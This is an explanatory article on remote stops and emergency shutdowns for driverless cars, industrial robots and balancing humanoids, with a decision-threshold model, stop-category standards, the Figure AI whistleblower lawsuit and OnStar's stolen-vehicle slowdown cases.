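# Remote shutdown of autonomous systems: when stopping is safe and when it fails

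## What a remote stop is and what it must be compared with

A remote stop is a command, sent from outside a machine, that halts the machine or takes away its means of moving or acting. Factory robots, trains, rockets and some passenger cars carry equipment for this, often something as simple as a relay that opens, a valve that shuts off fuel or a limit on the throttle. Such devices are especially appealing for machines that run on trained models, because nobody can list in advance everything a trained model may do, and a switch outside the model works without such a list.

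A driverless car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway has begun to weave within its lane and has twice braked for no visible reason. An operator in a control room sees this on a screen and has a switch that cuts the car's propulsion. If she uses it, the car will coast for hundreds of metres, slowing as lorries come up behind it, and stop wherever it happens to be. If she does not, the car may recover or it may hit someone. Whether cutting propulsion is the cautious choice depends on how likely the controller is to be faulty, and on how much harm a faulty controller would do on that stretch of road compared with a car without propulsion.

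### Stopped and safe

A safe state is a condition the machine can stay in without causing further harm. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Road-vehicle engineers also speak of a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of one ISO standard equated the two, while an ISO technical report distinguished them. They agree with the technical report, because a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose an unreasonable risk. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, likewise gives the purpose of the condition only as "to reduce the risk of a crash", as quoted by Brettin, Salem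 and colleagues (2026) in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

The risk that remains after a stop depends largely on where the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway traffic lane safe, that the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, and that a stop on an urban road is less critical because the speed difference to other traffic is smaller. This ordering is their judgement, and they attach no measured values to it. The kind of vehicle matters too. In the glossary entry *minimal risk condition* on the Connected Automated Driving website, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot. Drafting notes for the UN's rules on automated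 driving, which GlobalAutoRegs publishes, leave open whether the vehicle ends up in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. A stopped car can also do harm even if nobody hits it. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public records of automated vehicles that stopped as designed and then obstructed traffic or got in the way of emergency crews.

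If a machine can reach a safe state immediately, its designer can make it fail-safe, so that a fault such as lost power or lost signal stops it automatically. An aircraft in flight has no safe state nearby, so its critical systems must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. Stolte and colleagues apply these labels to a particular system and a particular combination of faults, not to a whole machine. In their example, two electric motors turn a car's steering rack. If one motor fails and goes limp, that motor has failed safely. The steering is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and "fail-degraded" if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely. Similarly, a propulsion cut may be a safe failure of the motor but a dangerous failure of the car.

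Industrial standards classify stops by what happens to the power. The trade publication Control Design describes three categories in NFPA 79, the American standard for industrial machinery. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators. Category 1 is a controlled stop followed by a power cut, and category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. The operator's switch resembles category 0, except that a car keeps rolling after it loses power.

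### Five links

Any remote stop has five parts: detection, decision, command, actuation and staying stopped. A learned system could handle nearly all of them, but the consequences would differ greatly from one part to another.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong. A person watching a screen can do it, as can a fixed limit on speed or a model trained to recognise odd behaviour. But using a human observer does not make detection independent of the suspect software. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator of a stranded vehicle gets most of her data from the vehicle's own driving system and sensors. Decision means judging whether the signs justify a stop, which a person, a fixed rule or a trained classifier could also do. Errors in detection or decision lead to either a missed stop or a spurious stop, which is a stop when nothing was wrong.

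The command then has to reach the machine. Lost link is the loss of the radio or network connection between a machine and its operator, and it defeats any stop that depends on a message arriving. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a signal repeated at short intervals whose absence makes the machine stop. A runaway machine then stops even if its radio is jammed or broken. But the machine also stops whenever a gap in coverage lasts longer than the permitted interval, wherever it happens to be.

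Actuation is the physical act, such as a relay opening, a valve closing or brakes gripping. In many automated vehicles, a remote "stop" is a request to the driving software to find a place and park. Actuation then depends on a learned system, and the command works only as well as the software whose behavior prompted it. Staying stopped is the link that people most easily forget. The EU rule that Kröger and Brettin cite lets a fully automated vehicle leave its stopped condition after its own self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone, so a faulty system could in principle certify its own recovery. They note that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes.

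A non-learned stop path is the chain from stop command to halted machine, built from fixed logic and hardware with no trained model. The definition deliberately allows trained models in detection and decision. A poor learned detector will stop the machine too often or too seldom, but the machine still halts once the command is sent, whereas a learned actuator can leave it running after the command.

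Separate links can still fail together. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several protections, or several machines, at once. A stop receiver that shares an antenna with the driving software is exposed to this kind of failure. Adding more copies of the same part does not help much. Kröger and Brettin refer to nuclear plants, where engineers learned that very low failure rates require diversity, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs. Several machines have already been lost at once. After a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), in the Cyprus Mail, reports the company's explanation that a spike in the cars' requests for human confirmation had delayed the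 replies.

### What a fixed mechanism gains and gives up

A relay that cuts propulsion has two states, and engineers can test both thousands of times, at every temperature the car will meet. The results hold whatever the controller computes, provided that none of its outputs can reach the relay's contacts. No test programme comes close to covering a trained driving model's inputs as thoroughly. The operator can also cut propulsion without knowing whether a camera, a software update or an intruder is making the car weave.

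The mechanism works without any information about where the machine is. Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It can end in a minimal risk condition, they write, "but so can any other maneuver". *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) shows how the danger of such a stop depends on location. It examines a driverless vehicle that follows a leading vehicle along the hard shoulder and has a stop mode, Safe Halt, in which it perceives nothing around it. If the vehicle fails to come to rest in that mode, it may enter the right-hand lane, among cars or a convoy of trucks. But the study gives an unintended switch into Safe Halt on a deceleration lane the mildest rating for controllability, because drivers entering such a lane are already braking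 or ready to brake.

One compromise is to give the stop function some information about the road. In the automated vehicle that Stolte and colleagues use as an example, the normal driving function also outputs an emergency path with a maximum speed for each part, and a separate stop function takes these as input. But if the driving function is faulty, the path may be wrong too.

### The decision rule

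The operator's problem has the same form as that of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the probabilities of disease at which the doctor's best choice changes. Let p be the probability that the controller is faulty, F the expected harm of continuing if it is faulty, K the expected harm of continuing if it is not, and S the expected harm of stopping now. Harm can be measured in any unit, such as serious injuries, as long as F, K and S all use the same one.

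Continuing costs pF + (1 − p)K on average, and stopping costs S. Stopping is better when S is the smaller of the two, which rearranges (for F greater than K) to:

p > (S − K) / (F − K)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faulty controller causes an average of 0.10 serious injuries before the trip ends and a healthy one causes 0.0001. Holding these two values constant isolates the effect of where the stop happens.

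| Where the machine is | S (invented) | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0.001 | about 0.9% |
| Motorway lane | 0.02 | about 20% |
| In the air over a town | 0.15 | no value of p |

On the quiet street, a faint suspicion of a fault is enough to justify a stop. On the motorway, the operator should be at least 20% sure. Over the town, the formula gives a threshold of about 150%, so even a certain fault does not justify the stop unless it threatens something worse than the fall. Because K is so small, the threshold is close to S divided by F, and an operator who can estimate only that ratio can still approximate the threshold.

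She also needs p, and an alarm is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one trip in 10,000 involves a faulty controller, and that a detector catches 99% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy trips. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is still only about 1%, which barely justifies a stop on the quiet street and is far too low to justify one on the motorway. If the detector cut propulsion automatically, about 99 in 100 of the trips it stopped would be healthy.

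The rule also assumes that there are only two options, but the operator may be able to slow the car, have it pull over or hand control to a person, each with its own S. The suspect controller usually has to steer the car as it pulls over, so S for pulling over depends on whether that controller is faulty. Suppose that on the motorway this S is 0.002 with a healthy controller and 0.06 with a faulty one (these numbers are invented, like the rest). The best choice is then to continue while p is below about 4.5%, to pull over from there to about 31%, and to cut propulsion only above that. Adding this option raises the threshold for the blind stop from 20% to 31%. Pauker and Kassirer's doctor likewise has a middle range of probabilities in which it is best to order a test before treating. Slowing down can serve the same purpose for a vehicle, because it lowers the harm of a fault and gives the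 operator time to investigate.

In one simulation, gentler braking led to fewer rear-end collisions. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. The roughly 186,000 starting scenes came from drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. When the remote car braked at 3.41 m/s² and the driver behind took two seconds to react, 49% or 73% of the scenes ended in a rear-end collision, depending on the model of that driver's braking. When the remote car braked half as hard, the figures fell to 19% and 35%. With a one-second reaction, they were 8 to 9% for the harder braking and about 1% for the gentler.

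These figures cannot be read as crash rates, because many of the scenes are successive moments of the same pair of vehicles, every scene has one car following another, and the simulation leaves out how often links fail. It also leaves out what a slowly stopping car might hit in front of it. Still, the results make it hard to justify setting S near zero in a city, even at modest speed, unless the road behind is clear.

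Handing control to a person is a limited option. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Tesla's remote staff may drive a car directly only at speeds up to ten miles per hour, and Waymo's only advise the software, so neither group could steer the weaving car at motorway speed. Kröger and Brettin doubt that a person who has been idle, and who may be watching several vehicles, will grasp such a situation quickly, and they expect errors. They also describe cases in which a car has stopped and both leaving it there and moving it carry an unacceptable risk. To prevent these, they suggest deciding before the trip that the car should not drive itself on any stretch of road where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it is able to.

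## Emergency stops on factory robots and walking robots

A factory can make stopping safe in advance. An industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor, usually behind a fence, so its designers know where it will be whenever somebody stops it. Stopping it means some lost production and perhaps a spoiled part, so S in the decision rule is close to zero, and a worker who even faintly suspects a fault should press the button. The popular idea of a kill switch as a red button that always works and always makes things safer comes from machines like this.

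### From the button to the brakes

A robot arm can move only while current flows through the closed contacts of its emergency stop button. Pressing the button opens the contacts and cuts the current, and a severed cable has the same effect. But a surge can weld the contacts together. An ordinary switch relies on a spring to separate them, and the spring may be too weak to break the weld. Emergency stop buttons therefore use forced-opening contacts, which are joined to the button by a rigid link so that the force of the hand breaks the weld.

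The button then latches, so it stays pressed in if a worker hits it and runs. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching compulsory in the second edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. The International Electrotechnical Commission had first issued a separate standard for latching buttons, IEC 60947-5-5, nine years earlier (IEC, 1997).

One press opens two contacts, each in its own circuit. If a forklift crushes the cable and two wires touch, current may bypass one open contact, but the other circuit still breaks. Both circuits, or channels, run to a safety relay, a small unit with fixed logic that switches off its outputs as soon as either channel opens. If only one channel opens, the relay also blocks the next reset, because the disagreement reveals a fault. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual of an ABB robot controller, gives all the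 controller's safety inputs "structure category 3" under the standard ISO 13849-1. In that category a single fault must not disable the safety function. (These structural categories run from B to 4 and have nothing to do with stop categories 0 to 2.)

The safety relay's outputs feed the coils of two contactors, heavy switches wired in series on the motors' power supply. When the coils lose current, springs open both contactors, and either one alone can cut the power. Each contactor also has a small auxiliary contact that moves with the main ones and signals their position to the relay. If one contactor has welded shut, the relay will not reset. Without that check, the first failure could stay hidden until the second contactor failed too, and the next press of the button would not cut the power.

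Many newer motor drives achieve the same result without a contactor. A function called safe torque off blocks the pulses that switch the drive's power transistors, so the motor can't produce torque. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches this function to stop category 0.

A machine still holds energy after its power is cut. A raised arm can fall, a moving one keeps its momentum, and a pneumatic cylinder may still hold compressed air. Robot arms usually have spring-applied brakes to stop them. A spring presses the brake pads against a disc, and an electromagnet holds them off while the machine has power, so losing power applies the brake. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close and friction in the joint is negligible, a raised arm drops about 5 cm and reaches about 1 m/s in that time. A real gearbox slows the fall, but a heavy gripper may still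 hit a hand directly beneath it.

Holding a machine still can also be the wrong response. Rollers that have drawn in someone's fingers may have to open or reverse. ISO (2015) lists reversing motion, braking and shielding among the functions an emergency stop can include.

Finally, the machine must stay stopped after an emergency stop. According to ISO's summary of the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015), a person must deliberately release the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart. The machine's instructions must also tell the user to inspect the machine before resetting it. A worker typically has to release the button, reset the safety relay and then give a separate start command. This is stricter than the EU rule that can let an automated car clear itself to drive on.

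Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* notes that the company's software block for emergency stops resets when a person presses the reset button and the signal rises, whereas ISO 13849-1 specifies a reset when the person releases the button and the signal falls. A short circuit that sends current into the reset wire produces a rising signal but not a falling one, so a reset on release is harder to trigger by accident. Schneider Electric makes the machine's builder responsible for the restart behaviour and advises that an additional start command may be necessary.

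### Why an emergency stop may keep the power on for a while

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines the same three stop categories as the American standard NFPA 79. According to Leuze, a maker of factory sensors, emergency stops use categories 0 and 1. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered so that the drive can hold the arm still, and a fault in the drive could move the arm while somebody is reaching in to free a colleague.

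ISO leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to a risk assessment. Category 0 depends on fewer parts, but the machine can take longer to stop. A heavy spindle may coast for many seconds without power, while a powered motor can brake it quickly. Control Design notes that computer-controlled milling and drilling machines often use category 1 emergency stops, and advises engineers to weigh stopping time and possible damage along with the risk to people.

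Category 1 has a weakness because it relies on the drive to brake the motor, and the drive may be the faulty part. One remedy is a timer, as in SS1-t, the drive function that SEW-EURODRIVE matches to category 1. The drive has a fixed time to slow the motor, after which the safety circuit removes the torque whether or not the motor has slowed. This limits how long a faulty drive can power the motor, but the failure is still serious. If the limit is half a second and the drive keeps an arm moving at 2 m/s, the arm travels another metre before it loses power. ABB's controller lets engineers choose between the two categories in its settings.

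Even a well-built emergency stop is only a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", not a primary means of reducing risk. Fences, interlocked gates and speed limits provide the main protection because they do not depend on somebody noticing the danger and pressing a button in time.

The standards also allow for cases where stopping can do harm. ISO 13850 exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce their risk, and Leuze adds that the stop must cover the entire machine "unless this would cause hazards". These clauses rarely matter for a bolted-down arm.

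### A stop button without a wire

A worker who walks around a large machine, or follows a mobile one, may carry a wireless station with a stop button. However reliable the button's contacts are, they cannot stop the machine by interrupting a current between it and the worker, because no wire connects them. IEC (2017) covers such equipment in IEC 62745, its standard for cableless control systems. According to the accompanying guidance, buyers should match the safety integrity of the controls to the machine's risk assessment.

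A wireless emergency stop replaces the current in a wired stop circuit with a heartbeat, a signal sent repeatedly from the control station. If the heartbeat is lost, the machine stops, as it would if a wire broke. Each message needs an address and a counter so that neither a neighbouring transmitter nor an old message repeated by a fault can keep the machine running. The receiver on the machine can operate the same safety relay and contactors as a wired button.

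A second problem arises when a machine is running normally without the portable station, perhaps from its fixed panel or another station. In an emergency, somebody may pick up the inactive station and press its button, which does nothing. The standard colours make this mistake more likely. Leuze explains that an emergency stop must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it "without thinking", and a person who reacts that way will not check the battery light first.

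An inactive station must therefore not look active. Designers can light the button red only while it is connected, cover it when it is inactive, or have workers lock unused stations away. At least one wired button should stay on the machine in case the portable one is unavailable.

If a fenced robot arm is set to stop whenever it loses its radio signal, a dropped signal causes only an unnecessary stop and some lost production. A two-legged robot that follows the same rule will fall when it loses the signal.

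### A robot that falls without power

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include robots with two or four legs and wheeled robots that balance. Even when such a robot is standing still, its motors and software constantly make small corrections to keep it upright, and a category 0 stop ends those corrections.

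A robot's mass m, the height h through which its centre of mass falls and the acceleration of gravity g give the energy of the fall. For a robot of 60 kg whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m:

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

A 10 kg weight dropped from 4.8 m lands with the same energy. The robot's forward motion at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s accounts for only about 68 joules, so most of the hazard comes from its upright posture. A 30 kg four-legged robot whose body drops 0.3 m releases about 88 joules, less than a fifth of the energy of the upright robot's fall.

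How the robot falls depends on its joints. If they go limp and the legs fold, the centre of mass falls almost freely for about 0.4 seconds and reaches 4 m/s. If spring-applied brakes lock the joints, the robot topples like a pole. A uniform pole 1.6 m tall, starting from rest at a 5° lean, takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor, and its top lands at nearly 7 m/s (25 km/h). Real robots will fall somewhat differently from either model, but these times leave a bystander little chance to move away.

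Brakes that lock the joints make a power cut safe for a robot arm, but they are only sometimes useful on a walking robot. They can prevent a fall if the robot is standing still with both feet flat. Even then, a firm push could topple a robot with feet 25 cm long and a centre of mass 0.8 m above the middle of them, because it tips once it leans about 9° forwards or backwards. In mid-stride, the centre of mass may already be outside the area that the feet support, and then brakes cannot prevent a fall.

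Another approach is a category 1 stop, in which the robot sits down before its power is cut. If sitting down takes three seconds, the motors and joints absorb the 470 joules at an average of about 160 watts, and the final power cut releases very little energy. A timer can enforce the cut, as it does in a factory drive. If the robot got stuck halfway down, it would still fall when the timer cut the power, but with about 235 joules left instead of 470.

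Sitting down requires nearly everything that walking requires. The robot needs to measure its tilt and joint angles, its motors and battery have to work, and its balance controller has to compute the right movements. It also needs a clear patch of floor, which a robot on a staircase or one carrying a heavy box may not have.

A walking robot can also stop its task, hold its arms still and keep balancing. This avoids a fall, and on a staircase it may be the only option that does. But it is a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered, and factory practice rules that out for emergencies. The arms can still hit someone, and if somebody pushes the robot, it may step in any direction to recover. The battery will also run down eventually. Standing still can serve as a first response while a person finds out what is wrong, but it gives no protection if the balance controller is faulty.

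A gentler stop therefore relies more on software that may be causing the problem. How much this matters depends on how the robot's software is divided. Some robots have one program that chooses tasks and another that keeps the body upright. If the task program sends the robot towards a person while the balance program works normally, sitting down is a good response. If the balance program has failed, the robot may be about to fall anyway, so there is less reason to avoid cutting the power. In a robot whose trained network commands every joint directly, one fault can both make the robot misbehave and leave it unable to sit down.

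The decision rule can express this. Let q be the probability that the balance controller is faulty, given that somebody has decided to stop the robot. Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting the power with a person nearby causes an average of 0.02 serious injuries. Making the robot sit down causes an average of 0.001 if the balance controller works and 0.03 if it is faulty, because the robot may lurch about before it falls. Sitting down is better when 0.001(1 − q) + 0.03q is less than 0.02, which is true when q is below about 66%. With these numbers, an operator should let the robot try to sit unless she has good evidence that the balance controller is faulty.

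If nobody is within reach, cutting the power is the better choice, because it works regardless of what the software is doing and the fall damages only the robot and whatever it lands on. Laboratories often get the same benefit by hanging a humanoid from an overhead frame during tests. A fence or a frame lowers S for the blind stop without any change to the robot, but a robot meant to help people at home cannot have either.

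### Standards that are still catching up

ISO (2025) published its revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025, in February 2025. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine that someone else will build into a finished installation, and it does not apply where the public has access. It also does not resolve the problem of balance. The proposal for the new standard on balancing robots, published by BSI, the British standards body, explains that the ISO 10218 standards do not address the risks of mobility. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the service robot standard, ISO 13482, does not cover industrial sites.

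ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It was still a working draft in June 2025. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the project to adopt it as a European standard. By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its members on a committee draft, which can still change substantially before publication. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots that rely entirely on a human operator to control their speed and direction. A second part, on fitting robots within the standard's scope into particular applications, is to follow.

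Research on the problem is further along than the safety standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. Fewer dealt with standards, and according to the review, the main safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing.

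China may move to compulsory rules for humanoid robots. Its industry ministry announced on 2 December 2026 that it would consult on plans for mandatory standards, including one for electrical safety and one for mechanical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua news agency). A separate ethics standard would require a one-touch control that switches off a robot's emotional mode. These are proposals to write standards, so it is too early to know what kind of emergency stop the standards will require.

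### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American company Figure AI partly concerns the emergency stop on its humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

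Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that, according to the complaint, Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees who worked near the robots. Figure allegedly cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the effort. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds allegations that the company dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and that employees stood close to robots without the necessary barriers or reliable stop controls. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, lists keeping a certified emergency stop among Gruendel's written recommendations.

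The complaint also alleges that, in tests, the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. It further alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No ruling appears to have been reported.

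If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel alleges, an emergency stop button would probably not have prevented it, because a punch is over before anyone can react. Keeping people away from the robot would have, and Gruendel says he asked for that too, telling the chief engineer to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots". A button would be more useful against a robot that keeps striking or walks towards someone, although cutting its power beside an employee could make it fall.

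A judgment may not settle whether the robots were unsafe. DDG explains that one of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. He could win under that law without proving that the emergency stop was inadequate, and Figure could win by showing that it dismissed him for other reasons.

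## OnStar's remote slowdown of stolen cars

Since 2008, General Motors (GM) has offered a way to remotely stop stolen cars on public roads, where no fence separates the car from other traffic and the driver does not want to stop. The feature, Stolen Vehicle Slowdown, is part of OnStar, GM's subscription service for emergency calls, navigation and theft recovery. It cuts engine power while the car is moving, but the thief can still steer and brake. It is the closest precedent for remotely cutting propulsion in a driverless car that is weaving, with the thief in place of the faulty controller.

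### From the theft report to a dead pedal

The owner first reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar. Automotive Fleet's *GM and OnStar Create Technology to Help Save Lives* (2008) describes the next steps. OnStar checks that the owner has not opted out of the slowdown, locates the car by GPS and gives the police its position. Once officers have a clear line of sight to the car, they may ask OnStar to slow it. OnStar then signals the car's powertrain to reduce engine power.

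Officers need to see the car because its reported position is too old to show where it would stop. OnStar updates the position about every 10 to 15 seconds, according to Neitzel's *How to catch a car thief*, a sponsored article on a police website. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 300 to 450 m in that time, which may take it from an open road into a busy junction. A police car behind the stolen one also shields it from other traffic. When a thief took a Camaro in Illinois in 2012, OnStar told the owner it could not act until an officer was behind the car (The Blaze, 2012).

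Before slowing the car, the OnStar adviser flashes its hazard lights so the officer can confirm it is the right one. Mays (2009), in *OnStar Stolen Vehicle Slowdown*, tried the system in an Impala and noted that the dashboard does not show the flashing, so the thief gets no obvious warning. Each car also has its own electronic code.

The car then stops responding to the accelerator and slows to an idle speed of 3 to 5 mph. In Mays's test, neither pumping the pedal nor stopping and shifting into reverse had any effect. The steering, brakes and lights kept working because the car still had electrical power. Losing power in a moving car can be deadly. In other GM cars, faulty ignition switches could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also kept the airbags from inflating, and GM paid compensation for 124 deaths.

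A second function, Remote Ignition Block, acts only after the engine is off and prevents a restart. Automotive Fleet (2009) reported its launch in July 2009. The block handles the last of the five links, staying stopped, and can also strand a thief who has parked. Benton Police in Arkansas say OnStar reportedly disabled the ignition of a stolen car outside a shop, and officers found the suspects nearby on foot.

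Immobilising a parked car avoids most of the danger of slowing a moving one, so S in the decision rule is close to zero unless someone urgently needs the car. OnStar's immobilisation service for parked cars in Mexico handles about 130 requests a month, according to Mexico Now's *300,000 Vehicles Now Connected to OnStar in Mexico*.

People make the decisions in this process, and the command works without a trained model. But it acts through the car's own powertrain electronics, so a fault there could stop it from working. A car that loses its connection also keeps running, so the system is not fail-safe. This is sensible for a private car, which would otherwise lose power in long tunnels.

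### How far the car travels without power

When a car loses engine power, air resistance, friction in the tyres and engine drag might slow it by 0.5 to 1 m/s every second. If the deceleration a is constant, a car with initial speed v stops in a time of v/a and a distance of v²/2a. The table compares coasting with hard braking at 7 m/s², both from 30 m/s.

| | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Speed after 100 m |
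|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting at 0.5 m/s² | 60 s | 900 m | 28 m/s |
| Coasting at 1 m/s² | 30 s | 450 m | 26 m/s |
| Hard braking at 7 m/s² | about 4 s | 64 m | already stopped |

A real car decelerates less evenly, because air resistance falls as it slows. The idling engine also keeps the car creeping forward at 3 to 5 mph, or roughly 100 m a minute, until somebody brakes.

A long coast gives following drivers more time to react. If a driver 60 m behind, also at 30 m/s, does nothing, he hits a hard-braking car after about four seconds but a coasting one only after 11 to 15 seconds. This fits the simulation by Brettin and colleagues, in which gentler braking led to fewer rear-end collisions. A coasting car's brake lights stay dark, but its flashing hazard lights at least partly make up for this.

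The risk of being hit from behind grows as the car slows to walking pace. A driver who comes over a crest at 30 m/s and sees the car 200 m ahead in his lane has about seven seconds to avoid it, and he may spend some of that time realising how slowly it is moving. A police car with its lights on reduces this risk considerably, but a driverless car will usually have no police escort when an operator cuts its propulsion from a control room.

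The same long coast gives a determined driver plenty of time to steer into a crowd or an oncoming car, almost as easily as before. After 100 m the car has lost at most 12% of its speed, and halfway through the coasting distance it is still moving at 21 m/s (76 km/h). The slowdown therefore works well against a driver trying to escape but poorly against one trying to hit a target close ahead. A faulty controller that still controlled the steering would also have hundreds of metres in which to cause a crash.

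Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travels much less far if the slowdown starts at a lower speed. From 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it coasts for about 90 to 180 m. Pursuit Response quotes an OnStar manager who says the service is meant to slow cars before a pursuit begins.

Hills can matter just as much. On a 5% descent, gravity pulls the car forward at about 0.49 m/s². A car that would slow at 0.5 m/s² on level ground would barely slow there, and on a steeper slope it would gain speed unless the driver braked. OnStar describes the final speed as 3 to 5 mph, depending on the terrain. The driver keeps power steering but still has to steer through bends, and a panicking thief may run off the road.

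### Stops on real roads

The slowdown first ended a chase in Visalia, California, on 18 October 2009. Krisher (2009), in *High-speed chase ends when OnStar halts stolen SUV*, reports that a man with a sawn-off shotgun took a Chevrolet Tahoe from its owner at about 3 a.m. The owner met a sheriff's deputy, who alerted the city police. They contacted OnStar and soon spotted the Tahoe, which sped away. OnStar then disabled the accelerator, and the car rolled to a halt. The driver ran, but his escape ended when he fell into a swimming pool.

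OnStar's president said the stop took 16 minutes from the time OnStar was notified, which doesn't include the time the owner spent looking for help. In Beloit, Wisconsin, the final part of the process, from the dispatcher's first alert to officers until the slowdown was complete, took eight minutes, according to Pursuit Response. These times are short for recovering a stolen car but would be far too long for stopping a driverless car that has begun to weave. Stopping that car would require completing some of the same checks in seconds.

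Police in Cleveland, Ohio, used OnStar in 2023 after a woman reported her SUV stolen and told officers it had the service. Jalopnik's *OnStar Helps Cleveland Police Shut Down Stolen Vehicle* reports that OnStar located the car and slowed it almost to a standstill, and that officers arrested the driver.

In an earlier Cleveland case, in January 2020, OnStar slowed a stolen car that had just reached Interstate 90. News 5 Cleveland (2020) describes officers walking along the motorway behind the car with their guns drawn while it rolled slowly on, its occupants holding their hands out of the windows. Even when the slowdown works as designed, a car still moving slowly along a motorway is not in a safe state.

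In Fresno County, California, deputies laid spike strips to stop a stolen truck, but the driver steered around them and only nicked a tyre. OnStar then slowed the truck to 5 mph, according to KFSN's *Fresno County deputies use OnStar to slow suspect in stolen vehicle* (2019), and deputies pinned it in an orchard.

Some stops went less smoothly. The Camaro in Illinois ran into bushes after its accelerator stopped working, but the thief was unhurt. OnStar's Canadian website describes another case in which a thief jumped out of an SUV while it was still rolling.

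In Sutter County, California, the car stopped without a crash, but the driver claimed to have a grenade and a five-year-old with him. CBS13's *OnStar Technology Crucial In Detaining Driver Who Led High-Speed Chase* reports that cameras on drones and a helicopter showed this was untrue. Officers eventually used tear gas and a police dog. After a slowdown in Shreveport, Louisiana, an armed man refused to surrender, and negotiators talked to him for hours through the car's hands-free system, which would not have worked if all electrical power had been cut.

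A ten-year-old boy in Michigan was the driver most like a faulty controller. Ramirez (2023) reports in *Mich. troopers pull over boy, 10, accused of stealing SUV* that he drove a Buick along Interstate 75 and did not pull over for state troopers. OnStar disabled the car after it bumped a guardrail. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Waiting for a professional driver to take over was not an option. A child who had already hit something was likely to do so again, so p in the decision rule was high.

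Police can lower S by choosing where the slowdown happens. In Maryland, officers waited for a carjacking suspect to leave a house, followed his route through OnStar and had the car slowed on a bridge. According to OnStar, police chose the bridge because the suspect would have nowhere to run, although a bridge without a hard shoulder is a poor place for an ordinary breakdown. He surrendered without incident. The best place to stop a car therefore depends partly on what its occupants may do next, which is not a concern with an empty driverless car.

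### What the use figures can show

GM's clearest count appears in Automotive Fleet's *Five Years Later, OnStar Slows Down Car Thieves* (2013), which reports nearly 250 slowdowns in five years and a rate at the time of five to seven a month. That was far below OnStar's early forecast, reported by Mays, of about 600 a year once the service was fully available.

In an undated article, Neitzel gives a newer average of 25 slowdowns a month, or about 300 a year. Neitzel also puts OnStar's theft cases at more than 1,500 a month, so about one in 60 involves a slowdown. Many stolen cars are probably parked by the time anyone finds them. GM's *Stay ahead of vehicle theft this summer with simple steps and OnStar* (2026) repeats the figure of 1,500 theft requests a month but doesn't give the number of slowdowns.

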